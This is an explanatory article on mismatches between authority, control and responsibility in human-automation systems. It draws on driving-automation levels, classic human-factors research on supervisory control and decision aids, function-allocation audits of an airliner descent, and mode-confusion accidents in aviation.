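# Mismatch between authority and responsibility in human-automation systems

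## Authority, control and responsibility when a machine does the work

Automation means giving a machine work that people used to do by hand or by judgement, such as holding an aircraft at its altitude, regulating a chemical plant or keeping a car in its lane. Usually a person stays to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Investigators, employers and courts then turn to that person for an explanation, even though sometimes the person could have done nothing about the failure. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, were already describing this mismatch in a steel mill in the 1970s. It has since appeared in cockpits, power stations, private cars and offices where staff check the output of AI systems.

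### What the words mean

A driver watches while her car steers itself within a motorway lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. Most people would call her "in charge" of the car, but that phrase covers several things that automation can separate.

*Authority* is the recognised power to decide or act on a function, including the power to stop or reverse what a machine does. The driver of a car with automated steering and braking has authority because she may brake, steer or switch the system off whenever she likes. *Control* is the actual capacity to change the outcome in the situation at hand. At 110 kilometres an hour, her car covers about 30 metres a second. If it fails to slow for a broken-down van 150 metres ahead, she has about five seconds to notice and brake, and she probably has control. If it veers towards a barrier one metre to the side, she has only a fraction of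 a second to react, so she no longer has control, although she still has the same authority to intervene.

*Responsibility* applies both before and after an event. Beforehand, a driver using an automated system has a duty to see that the car travels safely, which means watching the road and not using the system in conditions it cannot handle. Afterwards, she answers for the result. If the car hits a van, she has to explain herself to the van's owner and take the blame if her explanation is not good enough. A driver who reads messages for ten kilometres and arrives safely has failed in her duty but never has to answer for it, while one who watched the road faultlessly may still have to answer for a crash.

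*Liability* is responsibility that a court or regulator can enforce through damages, fines or punishment. It does not always match blame. People blame each other for many things that no court will act on, and the law can make an owner or an insurer pay for a crash that neither could have prevented.

A *mismatch* is any case in which one party is responsible for a function that another party or a machine controls. By this definition, the same driver in the same car is in a mismatch when she hits the barrier but probably not when she hits the van. Whether there is a mismatch depends on the situation, not on her job title or legal position.

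### Supervising instead of doing

In what engineers call supervisory control, a machine acts from moment to moment while a person monitors it and intervenes. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial process plants, Bainbridge (1983) identified two tasks left to the operator. The first is to check that the automatic system is working correctly, and the second is to call someone more experienced or take over if it is not. A *takeover* is the transfer of control from the machine to the person, whether the machine signals for it or the person decides on it.

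Cars now come with several versions of this arrangement, which the standards body SAE sorts into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here. The table follows the short descriptions in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), except for its last column, which comes from *Levels of Automation*, a chart by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA.

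| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Who is "fully responsible" for driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Supports the driver with both steering and speed | Supervises continually and intervenes when necessary | The driver |
| 3 | Drives, under defined conditions | Drives after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction | The chart gives the phrase to nobody |
| 4 | Drives, under defined conditions | Need not drive to keep the risk down | The system, within limited service areas |

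The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A contributor to the standard told the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that the group wanted "a very bright line" there, and that "Level 2-Plus", a phrase people had started using, does not exist. Up to Level 2, a car offers driver assistance, and a handout from the education campaign PAVE (2026) explains that the human is the driver even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. From Level 3 up, the car offers automated driving, and the person in the driver's seat is not driving while the feature is on. A useful test from Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* is that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

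A system's level of driving automation does not depend on how much of the trip the machine handles. Mercedes-Benz is bringing a system to the United States that works from the start of a journey to its destination, beginning in a few Californian cities in December 2026. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that it is a driver-assistance system, so the person behind the wheel remains the driver for the whole trip. Waymo's cars are the familiar example of Level 4, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses them as the benchmark for asking what Level 5 would require.

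SAE assigns these roles according to how the system is designed, not how the person behaves. Under its definitions, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. This makes sense for a classification, since otherwise people could escape their duty by ignoring it. But it also means that the level describes what the designers expect of a person, who can have the role of driver even when no driver could have changed the outcome. SAE presents the document as a taxonomy, not a safety standard.

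Level 3 is awkward because the person may do other things but must take over again when needed. The table of roles in *Level of Driving Automation* calls this person a "fallback-ready user", who must be receptive to requests to intervene and to certain vehicle failures, and must respond to requests in a timely manner. A duty to be reachable has therefore replaced the duty to watch. NHTSA's chart describes the driver as fully responsible at Level 2 and the system as fully responsible at Level 4, but describes neither that way at Level 3. Even at Level 4, the system can do the driving but cannot explain a death to the victim's family or pay damages. Some person or company has to do that, and the levels do not specify who.

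### Authority and responsibility on paper

Older rules for people in command of vehicles pair authority with responsibility. The US regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR, 14 CFR 91.3) makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" on it. In an emergency that calls for immediate action, the pilot may depart from any rule in that part of the regulations as far as the emergency requires. The pilot is answerable for doing so, because the head of the aviation agency can demand a written report afterwards. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, likens the position to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail.

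The rule cannot give the pilot control. This hardly matters when the pilot flies by hand, because the pilot is already in control. When the autopilot flies, the pilot keeps all the authority and responsibility, but how much control remains depends on how quickly the pilot can work out what the autopilot is doing and undo it. An override right, meaning a formal entitlement to reject or stop a machine's decision, cannot give a person control either.

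### Why control shrinks

Bainbridge's paper explains why a supervisor's control tends to shrink once a machine has taken over the routine work. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people would expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe an irony as a solution that makes the problem bigger, and they make the same criticism of their own field's reliance on training, procedures and design.

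The trouble starts when a designer regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to get rid of the operator. The designer can remove the operator only from tasks that the designer knows how to automate. The operator must still do the rest, an arbitrary set of tasks that includes handling abnormal conditions, and the designer may have given little thought to how to support that work.

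The operator is poorly prepared for these conditions. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring a machine may now be an inexperienced one. On taking over, the operator may make the process oscillate around its target, and then struggle to tell whether the instruments show a fault in the plant or the effect of a clumsy correction. The operator also lacks knowledge of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once has no time to do this. A takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

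Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in monitoring, the other half of the operator's job. The computer is there because it does the work better than the operator, yet the operator must check that it is doing the work well. A computer following fully specified rules processes more variables than a person can, and does so faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following the rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the computer was brought in because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for judging that either. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" and the job as a whole "very boring but very responsible".

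This argument is stronger in some settings than in others. Bainbridge was writing mainly about process plants, where people follow what is happening largely through instruments. A driver on the motorway may hold a lane less precisely than her car does and still see that there is a van in front of her, because recognising a gross failure often takes less skill than doing the task. The argument is strongest where a wrong decision looks much like a right one, and where the failure is fast. For failures that unfold within a few seconds without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response instead of a human backstop. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Where people remain the backstop, she expected the most successful automated systems to need the most operator training, because their operators get the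 least practice.

### Woods's double bind

Two years later, David Woods of the Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh shifted the discussion from control rooms to decision-making. His article, *Cognitive Technologies*, dealt with the AI programs of the time that offered expert advice, for example on a medical diagnosis.

In his hypothetical example, the user starts a session, and the program controls data gathering while the user fetches the data it requests. The program then offers a solution, perhaps with a justification, and the user acts on it or overrides it. The developers consider the program a success if its solutions are "usually" correct, which concedes that some are wrong and that the user has to catch them.

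The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the program. Woods questioned whether that authority exists in practice. The program does all the problem solving, so the user can only accept or reject its solution. Woods called this position a *responsibility-authority double bind* and saw a great danger that people in it would drift to one of two extremes. Some would always reject the output, if necessary by finding or inventing reasons to call the machine unreliable. Others would leave every decision to the machine, whatever the circumstances, because the consequences for them of a mistaken override would be too serious.

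Woods pointed to a model that describes a person filtering a machine's output by how well the person can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and how much evidence the person wants before accepting or rejecting one. Suppose the program is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the user cannot tell the good solutions from the bad. Accepting everything lets through five bad solutions, and rejecting everything throws out 95 good ones. If following a bad solution does the user more than 19 times as much harm as throwing out a good one, the user does best to reject every time. If it does less harm than that, the user does best to accept every time. Accepting some and rejecting others never beats the better of these two policies. Someone who drifts toward accepting or rejecting everything may therefore be responding reasonably to a job that offers no way to judge individual cases, and urging them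 to be more vigilant will not give them one.

The motorway driver has a milder form of this choice. She can leave the system on or switch it off, but she has little say in how it steers while it is on. Bainbridge came across a similar case in a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching the process to manual. She told the story to show how much workers value their skill, so it is weak evidence for Woods, but control room operators who always switch to manual are rejecting the automation.

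Woods contrasted consulting a computer with referral to a human specialist. A doctor who refers a patient to a cardiologist generally hands over both authority and responsibility for the problem. A computer consultant also takes over the problem solving, but the person who consulted it remains responsible.

He did not present the effect as his own discovery. For decision aids outside AI, he cited Fitter and Sime's 1980 chapter on responsibility and shared decision making. For automatic control, he cited a 1976 human factors report on a hot strip mill at the steelmaker Hoogovens, where automation had failed to address the operator's new role as supervisor. The article gives no figures from either, so it is better read as a well-argued warning than as a measurement of how often people drift. Its most vivid example is a quotation about chip design, in which an engineer lets the layout program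 do the whole job. The program leaves five wires unconnected, and the engineer has to fix them without knowing why it placed anything where it did, so he ends up rethinking the problem from the beginning.

Woods's remedy was to stop building machines that give users finished solutions. A program could instead criticise the user's plan, warn of side effects or report consequences, acting as a staff member while the person stays in charge of the problem.

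In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) later described how the bind can affect a person's reputation. Even if the machine's output is called "advice", the user can be judged wrong with hindsight in three ways: by rejecting a correct solution, by following an incorrect one, or by rightly distrusting the machine and then failing to solve the problem alone. They also widened the term to cover anyone who is responsible for an outcome but lacks the authority to take the actions that seem necessary. They described the research on separating authority from responsibility as limited but consistent. The aviation researcher Billings had already concluded in 1991 that people who are to stay responsible for safety must keep effective authority, which is close to what control means here.

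Authority and responsibility can be mismatched even where no computer is involved. Woods and colleagues describe Hirschhorn's 1993 study of a nuclear power plant whose managers, after the Three Mile Island accident, demanded word-for-word compliance with written procedures. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Workers would be in the wrong if they broke a procedure, even a bad one, or followed one that turned out to be bad, and licensed workers could be fined personally. They coped by covertly working around the rules, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

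### Control without responsibility

The plant's managers decided how the work would be done, and the workers answered for the results. In a mismatch, the authority often lies with someone who doesn't answer for the outcome. The engineers who decided how sharply the motorway driver's car may steer, and how much warning it gives before it hands back control, determined much of what happens in her fraction of a second beside the barrier. They made those decisions long before, and nobody at the roadside will ask them about it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who absorbs the blame in such a system a "moral crumple zone". Bainbridge listed designers' errors as a major source of operating problems, and observed that people who had collected data on these errors were reluctant to publish, partly because the figures were hard to interpret.

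*Behind Human Error* opens with a parable about an operator who must enter one number when a screen flashes A and a different one when it flashes B. One day he enters the A number when the screen flashes B, and the machine blows up instead of shutting down. Many people blame operator error. When some supposedly enlightened people blame the organisation instead, the managers protest that they did not enter the number, and the designers protest that they followed the rules of their profession. Both groups had far more control over the screen than the operator did. But they also say that they could not have known the consequences and had deadlines and budgets to meet, and someone in the crowd points out that the critics are judging with hindsight. The critics have no ready answer. Having control over a system is a good reason to question someone, but it is not enough to show that they deserve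 the blame.

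## Mapping who acts, who can stop it and who answers

Designers and investigators can look for mismatches without first settling whom to blame by listing the functions that make up a job and recording who does each one and who answers for it. Job titles are too coarse for this. An airline captain commands the whole flight, but during a descent the crew, several machines and an air traffic controller each do part of the work.

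### Filling in the table

For each function, the auditor records:

- who executes it from moment to moment
- who can start, change or stop it
- who has the information to tell whether it is going well
- who has the duty to see that it goes well
- who will answer if it fails

The auditor then marks every row unless the same party has the duty, has the information, acts, can stop the action and will answer for it. The marked rows need a closer look, but a mark does not prove a mismatch, because the person may still have control. For example, a pilot who sees the autopilot drifting slowly off its heading can disconnect it, so that arrangement requires only some attention.

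Each function should be small enough to have one executor. "Fly the descent" is too big, while "hold the airspeed" is about right. The entries should also describe what each party can do in actual operation, rather than what the manual allows. A crew may be entitled to change the route in the flight computer, but that authority is of little use if the change takes many keystrokes and the controller wants the turn immediately.

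Some cells may stay empty. *Models for responsibility assignment* lists six kinds of "responsibility vulnerability", a state in which someone may fail to carry out a responsibility and cause the wider system to fail. The first is a critical task assigned to nobody. An empty duty cell is more urgent than a marked row because nobody is supposed to be watching.

### An airliner descending on autopilot and autothrottle

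*Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, Johnson's report for NASA, simulates a Boeing 747-400 descending from 31,000 feet into Los Angeles. The autopilot steers the aircraft and sets its pitch, and the autothrottle sets engine thrust. Both take their targets from the flight management system (FMS), a computer that holds the planned route. The crew receive the air traffic controller's instructions and type them in.

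The table below adapts Johnson's division of the work and treats the two pilots as one crew. Its last columns apply the rule that the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft.

| Function | Executes | Can start, change or stop it | Has the information | Has the duty | Answers | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the heading | Autopilot | Crew | Crew, from the display | Crew | Crew | Yes |
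| Hold the vertical speed | Autopilot | Crew | Crew, from the display | Crew | Crew | Yes |
| Hold the airspeed | Autothrottle | Crew | Crew, from the display | Crew | Crew | Yes |
| Switch between vertical modes | Autopilot and FMS | Crew, by selecting another mode | Crew in part: they see the present mode, not what will trigger the next | Crew | Crew | Yes |
| Set altitude and speed targets along the path | FMS | Crew, by reprogramming | Crew, if they compare the targets with the chart | Crew | Crew | Yes |
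| Move on to the next waypoint | FMS | Crew, by reprogramming | Crew, if they check which waypoint is active | Crew | Crew | Yes |
| Clear the aircraft to a lower altitude | Controller | Controller; the crew can only ask | Controller | Controller | Controller | No |
| Receive clearances and enter them | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew | No |
| Extend flaps, landing gear and speed brakes | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew | No |
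| Run the briefing and checklists | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew | No |

The six marked rows are not equally worrying. A wrong heading or airspeed shows on a display, and the crew can correct it in a step or two. A wrong altitude target looks like a right one until somebody compares it with the chart. Vertical modes are the most worrying, because one button can produce several behaviours depending on where the aircraft is relative to its planned path and its cleared altitude. A crew can therefore read the mode correctly and still not know what the aircraft will do next, which is one way mode confusion begins.

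### The monitoring that no task list shows

Every marked row creates work, for reasons that Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, engineers at Georgia Tech, explained in a 2014 review of the requirements for any division of work between people and machines. They used "authority" narrowly to mean being assigned to carry out a function, and "responsibility" to mean being accountable for its outcome.

Their basic requirement is that each party must be capable of every function it receives. When designers give a job to a human colleague, they ask whether that person can both do it and answer for it, but with a machine they usually ask only whether it can do the job in expected conditions. Because the machine cannot be accountable, a person remains accountable and now has to supervise it.

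Feigh and Pritchett separated *taskwork*, which someone must do however the team divides the work, from *teamwork*, which exists only because of the division. Supervising the autothrottle is teamwork. A designer who lists the tasks the machine has taken over will see that the pilot no longer moves the throttles, but can easily miss that the pilot must now check the speed, the target and the mode. Feigh and Pritchett expected that busy or complacent people would often check less diligently than the design implicitly requires.

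The amount of extra work depends on how the crew and the automation share the work of the flight. Johnson compared four arrangements, each divided into ten functions, and counted a mismatch wherever the machine executed a function the pilot remained responsible for. Pritchett, Kim and Feigh then presented measures of this kind in *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), again using a simulated descent. The number of checks below comes from the task lists in Johnson's report.

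| Arrangement | Mismatched functions | Checks listed under them | Mismatched functions if basic flying counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMS flies the path and receives the controller's instructions directly | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| FMS flies the path; the pilot receives and enters instructions | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| FMS handles the route; the pilot sets altitude and speed targets | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Pilot sets all the targets; the autopilot and autothrottle hold them | 0 | 0 | 3 |

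The last column is included because Johnson's figure of zero depends on treating the automation as responsible for heading, vertical speed and airspeed, on the ground that regulators have certified it for those basic tasks. Certification is good evidence that the machine can do them, but it does not release the captain from answering for them. An auditor who wants to know where a person is exposed should therefore use the higher figures.

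In the simulated flights, the pilot had to do more monitoring because of the mismatch between authority and responsibility under the two most automated arrangements. Automation changed the pilot's work more than it reduced it. The pilot performed slightly fewer actions under the most automated arrangement than under the most manual one, but the total time spent on them may not have differed significantly. The simulated pilot stopped making the checks caused by the mismatch when it was only reacting to events or had reached a limit on simultaneous tasks.

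That last result is limited because Johnson programmed the reactive pilot to do only the most essential monitoring, and generally gave monitoring a lower priority than other work. The simulation can therefore show which checks a design depends on, but it cannot show that real pilots drop them.

*Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under one controller. It combined five ways of dividing execution between air and ground with five ways of dividing responsibility. Across the 25 combinations, the total demand on a crew or controller depended more on what they were responsible for than on what they executed. The simulated people performed monitoring tasks instantly and perfectly, so the study shows how the work is distributed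 but not how well people would do it. Even so, a staffing plan based only on who executes each task will underestimate the load on whoever is responsible for it.

### Keeping responsibility within ability

The table shows where responsibility and execution fall to different parties, but not how much responsibility a person can reasonably bear. Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed a rule for this in 2012, drawing on their work on highly automated cars. They use authority and responsibility in their ordinary senses, not Feigh and Pritchett's narrower ones, and add *ability*, meaning the skill and means to perceive, decide and act, including enough time. They use *control* to mean actually influencing the situation, so control as used here is closer to their *ability*.

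In short, responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Anyone who is to exercise control needs enough of both ability and authority to do it, and even then must actually use them. Each relation fails in its own way:

- *Authority exceeds ability.* Flemisch and colleagues call this unwise, since the person may act but cannot act well. Their own prototype car broke the rule deliberately. In an emergency too fast for the driver, the automation took over, yet the driver could still override it, because the law at the time required that.
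- *Authority falls short of what control needs.* Someone who could handle the situation is not allowed to. People who rate their own abilities highly also tend to want authority to match.
- *Responsibility exceeds authority or ability.* They call this unfair. In the extreme case, the automation does the whole task and the human keeps all the responsibility.

A person who seemed to have no responsibility may well be held to account afterwards if they were able and allowed to help but did nothing.

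Even a well-proportioned design can fail if the driver's idea of who is in control doesn't match what the automation is doing. If each leaves the driving to the other, nobody controls the car. If both try to drive at once, their inputs conflict, which annoys drivers but is usually less dangerous. To guard against leaving the car uncontrolled, the prototype kept the automation engaged until there were clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as force on the steering wheel or a pedal.

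For the airliner, the rule highlights the row for vertical modes, where the crew have full authority to choose another mode and full responsibility for the result, but only part of the information they need to use that authority in time. The rule is a design principle argued from examples, not an experimental finding, and it has no units of measurement. Courts may divide responsibility into percentages after an accident, but it usually can't be divided so exactly beforehand, although one measure based on entropy is intended to calculate the human share.

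### Repairing a marked row

In one row, the FMS sets altitude and speed targets, but the crew are responsible for them. There are three basic ways to fix this mismatch.

One way to remove the mismatch is to move the authority to the crew, who then choose the targets themselves on a control panel. In Johnson's simulations, this direct control worked better when the controller cleared the descent late, because the pilot could quickly estimate and command the vertical speed needed. The FMS did better in an unexpected tailwind, which called for constant small corrections. Although it removes the mismatch, direct control also gave a pilot who planned ahead the heaviest workload of any arrangement. Alerts interrupted about one checklist or briefing per flight, compared with about one in every five flights when the FMS set the targets.

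Authority can also move towards the machine. Inagaki and Sheridan dispute the common doctrine that a human must always have final authority over automation. They argue that whether the human should have it depends on the context, because human capabilities are limited and authority is tied to responsibility. This fits Bainbridge's preference for automatic responses to very fast failures. But moving authority to the machine worsens the mismatch if the crew still answer for what it does.

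Responsibility must therefore move as well, to an organisation that can test and change the machine. The computers that run modern jet engines come close to this arrangement. Pilots cannot correct them in flight, so certifiers take particular care to examine whether the computers can work alone, and the crew's main safeguard is to refuse to take off if something seems wrong. Responsibility for the FMS is harder to move because its targets depend partly on what the crew type. An auditor could split the row, making the crew responsible for the entry and the manufacturer for the calculation.

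The remaining option is to *add information and time*. The simulated flight deck already does some of this. When the aircraft is 10 knots faster than planned, the crew receive a message that they need more drag, and they can extend the speed brakes. Once the equipment exists, this is often the only affordable repair. Feigh and Pritchett warned that organisations that discover a bad division of work late tend to patch it with procedures and training because redesign costs too much. Adding information and time is also the weakest repair, since it relies on the same monitoring that busy people neglect. It suits problems that develop over minutes and leave the crew a real choice.

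### Pressures and decisions outside the table

An audit goes through functions one at a time, but functions affect each other. The row for the controller's clearance has no mark, because the controller gives it and answers for it. But if the clearance comes late, the aircraft is too high, and the crew must work much harder to meet the altitude limits further down. Auditors should go through the table again for a few difficult situations, such as a late clearance, a sudden change of route or a strong tailwind.

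Informal pressure is harder to record. Woods and colleagues describe an aircraft that has been de-iced and is waiting in the queue for take-off. The protection wears off with time, and if the crew go back for more, they must rejoin the queue and delay the flight further. This dilemma arises from where the airport de-ices aircraft relative to where they wait, and the crew chose neither location. The audit row for this decision would still show no problem, because the crew decide, can see the delay growing and answer for the result.

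Interviews and job descriptions may not reveal these pressures. According to Woods and colleagues, conventional task analysis is too fine-grained to detect them, formal job descriptions rarely explain how to resolve them, and experts may not realize they are making a trade-off. Management may also send messages that contradict its written policy, for instance by whom it punishes after an accident. An auditor can learn more by asking how management treated the last crew who turned back.

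Upstream decisions need their own rows. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier framework from a person and a machine to organisations and society. It adopts a diagram from chemical industry safety work, with the critical event in the middle, what led up to it on the left and what could limit the harm on the right. For the aircraft in the queue, the left side would include the airport's layout. The auditor can then ask the usual questions about the layout: who chose it, who could change it, who hears about crews being delayed, and who will answer if one of them takes off with ice on the wings.

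## Checking whether the operator can tell what the automation is doing

During the airliner's descent, the crew could see which vertical mode the automation was in but not what would trigger the next one. A *mode* is a setting that determines what a machine does and how it interprets a person's inputs. On the early Airbus A320, the digits "-32" on the autopilot panel meant a descent at an angle of 3.2 degrees in one mode and a descent at 3,200 feet a minute in another. A pilot who enters a number meant for one mode while the automation is in another makes a *mode error*. The error comes from *mode confusion*, a false belief about which mode the automation is in and so what it will do next.

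Psychologists first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, which act only when someone presses a key. An autopilot can change mode by itself and keep flying, so a pilot can also make a mode error by doing nothing. Pilots began reporting the problem in the late 1980s, according to Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, and aviation still has the best records of it.

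### How modes change without anyone selecting them

In an *automatic mode change*, the automation switches modes without the pilot selecting the new one at that moment. Many of these changes are routine. For example, when an aircraft climbing to 10,000 feet reaches that altitude, the autopilot switches from climbing to holding altitude. Others protect the aircraft. On the Boeing 737-300, a pilot can command a rate of climb, but if the climb is so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the automation abandons that rate and switches to a mode that protects the speed. The aircraft may then climb at a very different rate even though the pilot has touched nothing.

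*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses the term *indirect mode change* for any change the system makes based on its interpretation of pilot inputs, its internal logic and the conditions it senses. The term includes the automatic changes above. The hardest ones to follow are side effects of something the pilot did for another reason.

An A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 after a change of this kind. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain that pilots could activate OPEN DESCENT mode in three ways. In this mode the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by descending. One way to activate it was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. The pilot apparently did this without realising the aircraft was that close to its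 target, so he had no reason to expect a new mode or to look for one on the display. The crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact, which was too late with the engines at idle.

### Strong, silent and hard to direct

Woods described the double bind in the 1980s and studied airline pilots with Nadine Sarter in the 1990s. They came to describe cockpit automation as strong, sometimes silent, and difficult to direct when time is short.

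*Strong* automation can carry out long sequences of actions without a fresh instruction, and *silent* automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A third problem is that operators can have trouble getting the automation to do something else. One 737-300 pilot described a final approach on which the controller suddenly told the crew to stop descending and turn 90 degrees. They tried the altitude and heading modes, but neither would replace the approach mode, and they eventually switched all the automation off.

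Operators can be unable to tell what the automation is doing even when the information is all on a screen. Woods and Sarter distinguish the presence of data from *observability*, which concerns how much mental work a person must do to interpret it. Mode indications are short abbreviations on a display, and one pilot complained that changes could go unnoticed unless you stared at it. Crews therefore tended to discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior rather than the displays, for example when it flew through the altitude where they expected it to level off, and by then there may not be enough time to recover.

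On this account, a mode error occurs when a machine responds differently to the same input at different times and its user has lost track of which mode it is in. The risk is greatest when the machine acts without an immediate instruction, the user doesn't fully understand how it works, and the feedback is weak.

### What pilots knew when researchers asked them

Sarter and Woods first sent a survey to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, about two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that there were modes and features of the flight management system they did not understand. These figures may overstate the problem, because only 15 percent of the pilots replied and those who had been surprised had more reason to. The survey was more useful for its descriptions of incidents, which included 28 reports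 of mode changes the pilots had not commanded.

Sarter then watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. They soon mastered the standard procedures, but even in the last sessions many had trouble with unfamiliar situations. Some could describe how the automatic throttle behaved during a normal take-off but could not apply this to an abandoned one, a problem psychologists call *inert knowledge*.

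In the third study, 20 pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had experience with automated cockpits, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built the flight around situations that had caused trouble in the earlier studies and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods.

| What the pilot had to do | Result among 20 pilots |
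|---|---|
| Say how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 disconnected the autothrottle unprompted; 16 left this step out |
| Predict the two main mode indications during the take-off run | 5 predicted both |
| Say when the go-around mode becomes available on the way down | 5 knew the altitude |
| Say how to leave the approach mode once it is following the landing beams | 3 knew all three ways; 7 knew none |

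The first result matters because, at that speed, the autothrottle would push the levers forward again after the pilot pulled them back. One of the four who got it right thought disconnecting was simply the standard procedure. Later in the flight, the researchers removed the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though the symbols had disappeared from the display they were looking at.

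The participants were volunteers who flew one type of aircraft, and the take-off question tested what they said rather than what they would physically have done. Some of them argued that they could have held the levers back. But the study put every participant into situations that most pilots rarely meet, which a survey cannot do. It also suggested that pilots underestimate the gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots with more hours in automated cockpits did clearly better on only three of the tasks.

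The problem persisted in newer aircraft. Sarter and Woods (*Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, 2000) still found mode errors and surprises in a full simulation of the A320, and pilots seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late or not at all. Researchers later tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots and found that they watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than the mode indications. The pilots often missed automatic mode changes, or saw an indication without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

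### Four accidents

#### Air Inter 148, 1992

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg descended into high ground at about 3,300 feet a minute. The approach called for a descent angle of roughly 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute at a typical approach speed. The crew had probably entered the digits for the angle while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, although the French investigators could not establish this for certain.

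*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) describes the information available to the A320's crew. The crew used the same knob and window to set either vertical speed or angle of descent, and switched between the two modes with a push-button. The window showed two digits in both modes, with a small label to identify the mode. The captain probably flew by a transparent display in front of the windscreen, which did not show the mode, and the aircraft had no system to warn of approaching ground. The crew could have inferred the error from the rate of descent during the last 47 seconds or so before impact. Both pilots were new to the A320, and airline pilots were not used to commanding an angle of descent. The manufacturer later changed the window to show vertical speed with four digits.

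#### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which commands the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. The captain noticed and told him to disengage go-around mode. Instead, the crew engaged the autopilot with that mode still active, and the first officer kept pushing the control column forward to descend to the runway.

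On that aircraft, pushing the column in this mode did not disconnect the autopilot. The autopilot countered his push by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, until it pitched the nose strongly upward. When the captain took over and tried to climb away, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

The crew knew which mode they were in, because it was on the display and the captain said it aloud, but they did not understand what the mode would do when a pilot pushed against it. The heavy control column was a clue that something was opposing them, but they had no direct warning that the stabiliser had moved so far. Japan's investigators found that neither pilot understood the automatic flight system well enough, and that unclear passages in the manufacturer's manual had contributed. Airbus had already issued a modification that would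 let a pilot disconnect the autopilot by pushing hard enough on the control column, but the airline had not yet fitted it to this aircraft.

#### Asiana 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying selected a mode that made the aircraft start to climb toward the altitude set on the panel. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot put them and no longer controls the speed. The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target speed and hit the seawall in front of the runway, killing three passengers.

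The display showed the word HOLD but did not explain that the system that normally adds power when the aircraft gets too slow would not do so now. The pilot expected that it would. The crew could see they were in trouble without understanding HOLD, because the airspeed was in front of them and lights beside the runway showed that they were too low. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the automation inadequately, and that the pilot flying had too little training in planning and flying visual approaches.

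#### Air France 447, 2009

On the night of 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched from *normal law*, in which computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to *alternate law*, which lacks that protection.

The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Then the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, where the computers treated the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the air as unreliable, so the warning stopped when the stall was deepest. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid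 again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected. The crash killed all 228 people aboard and led to years of criminal proceedings in France.

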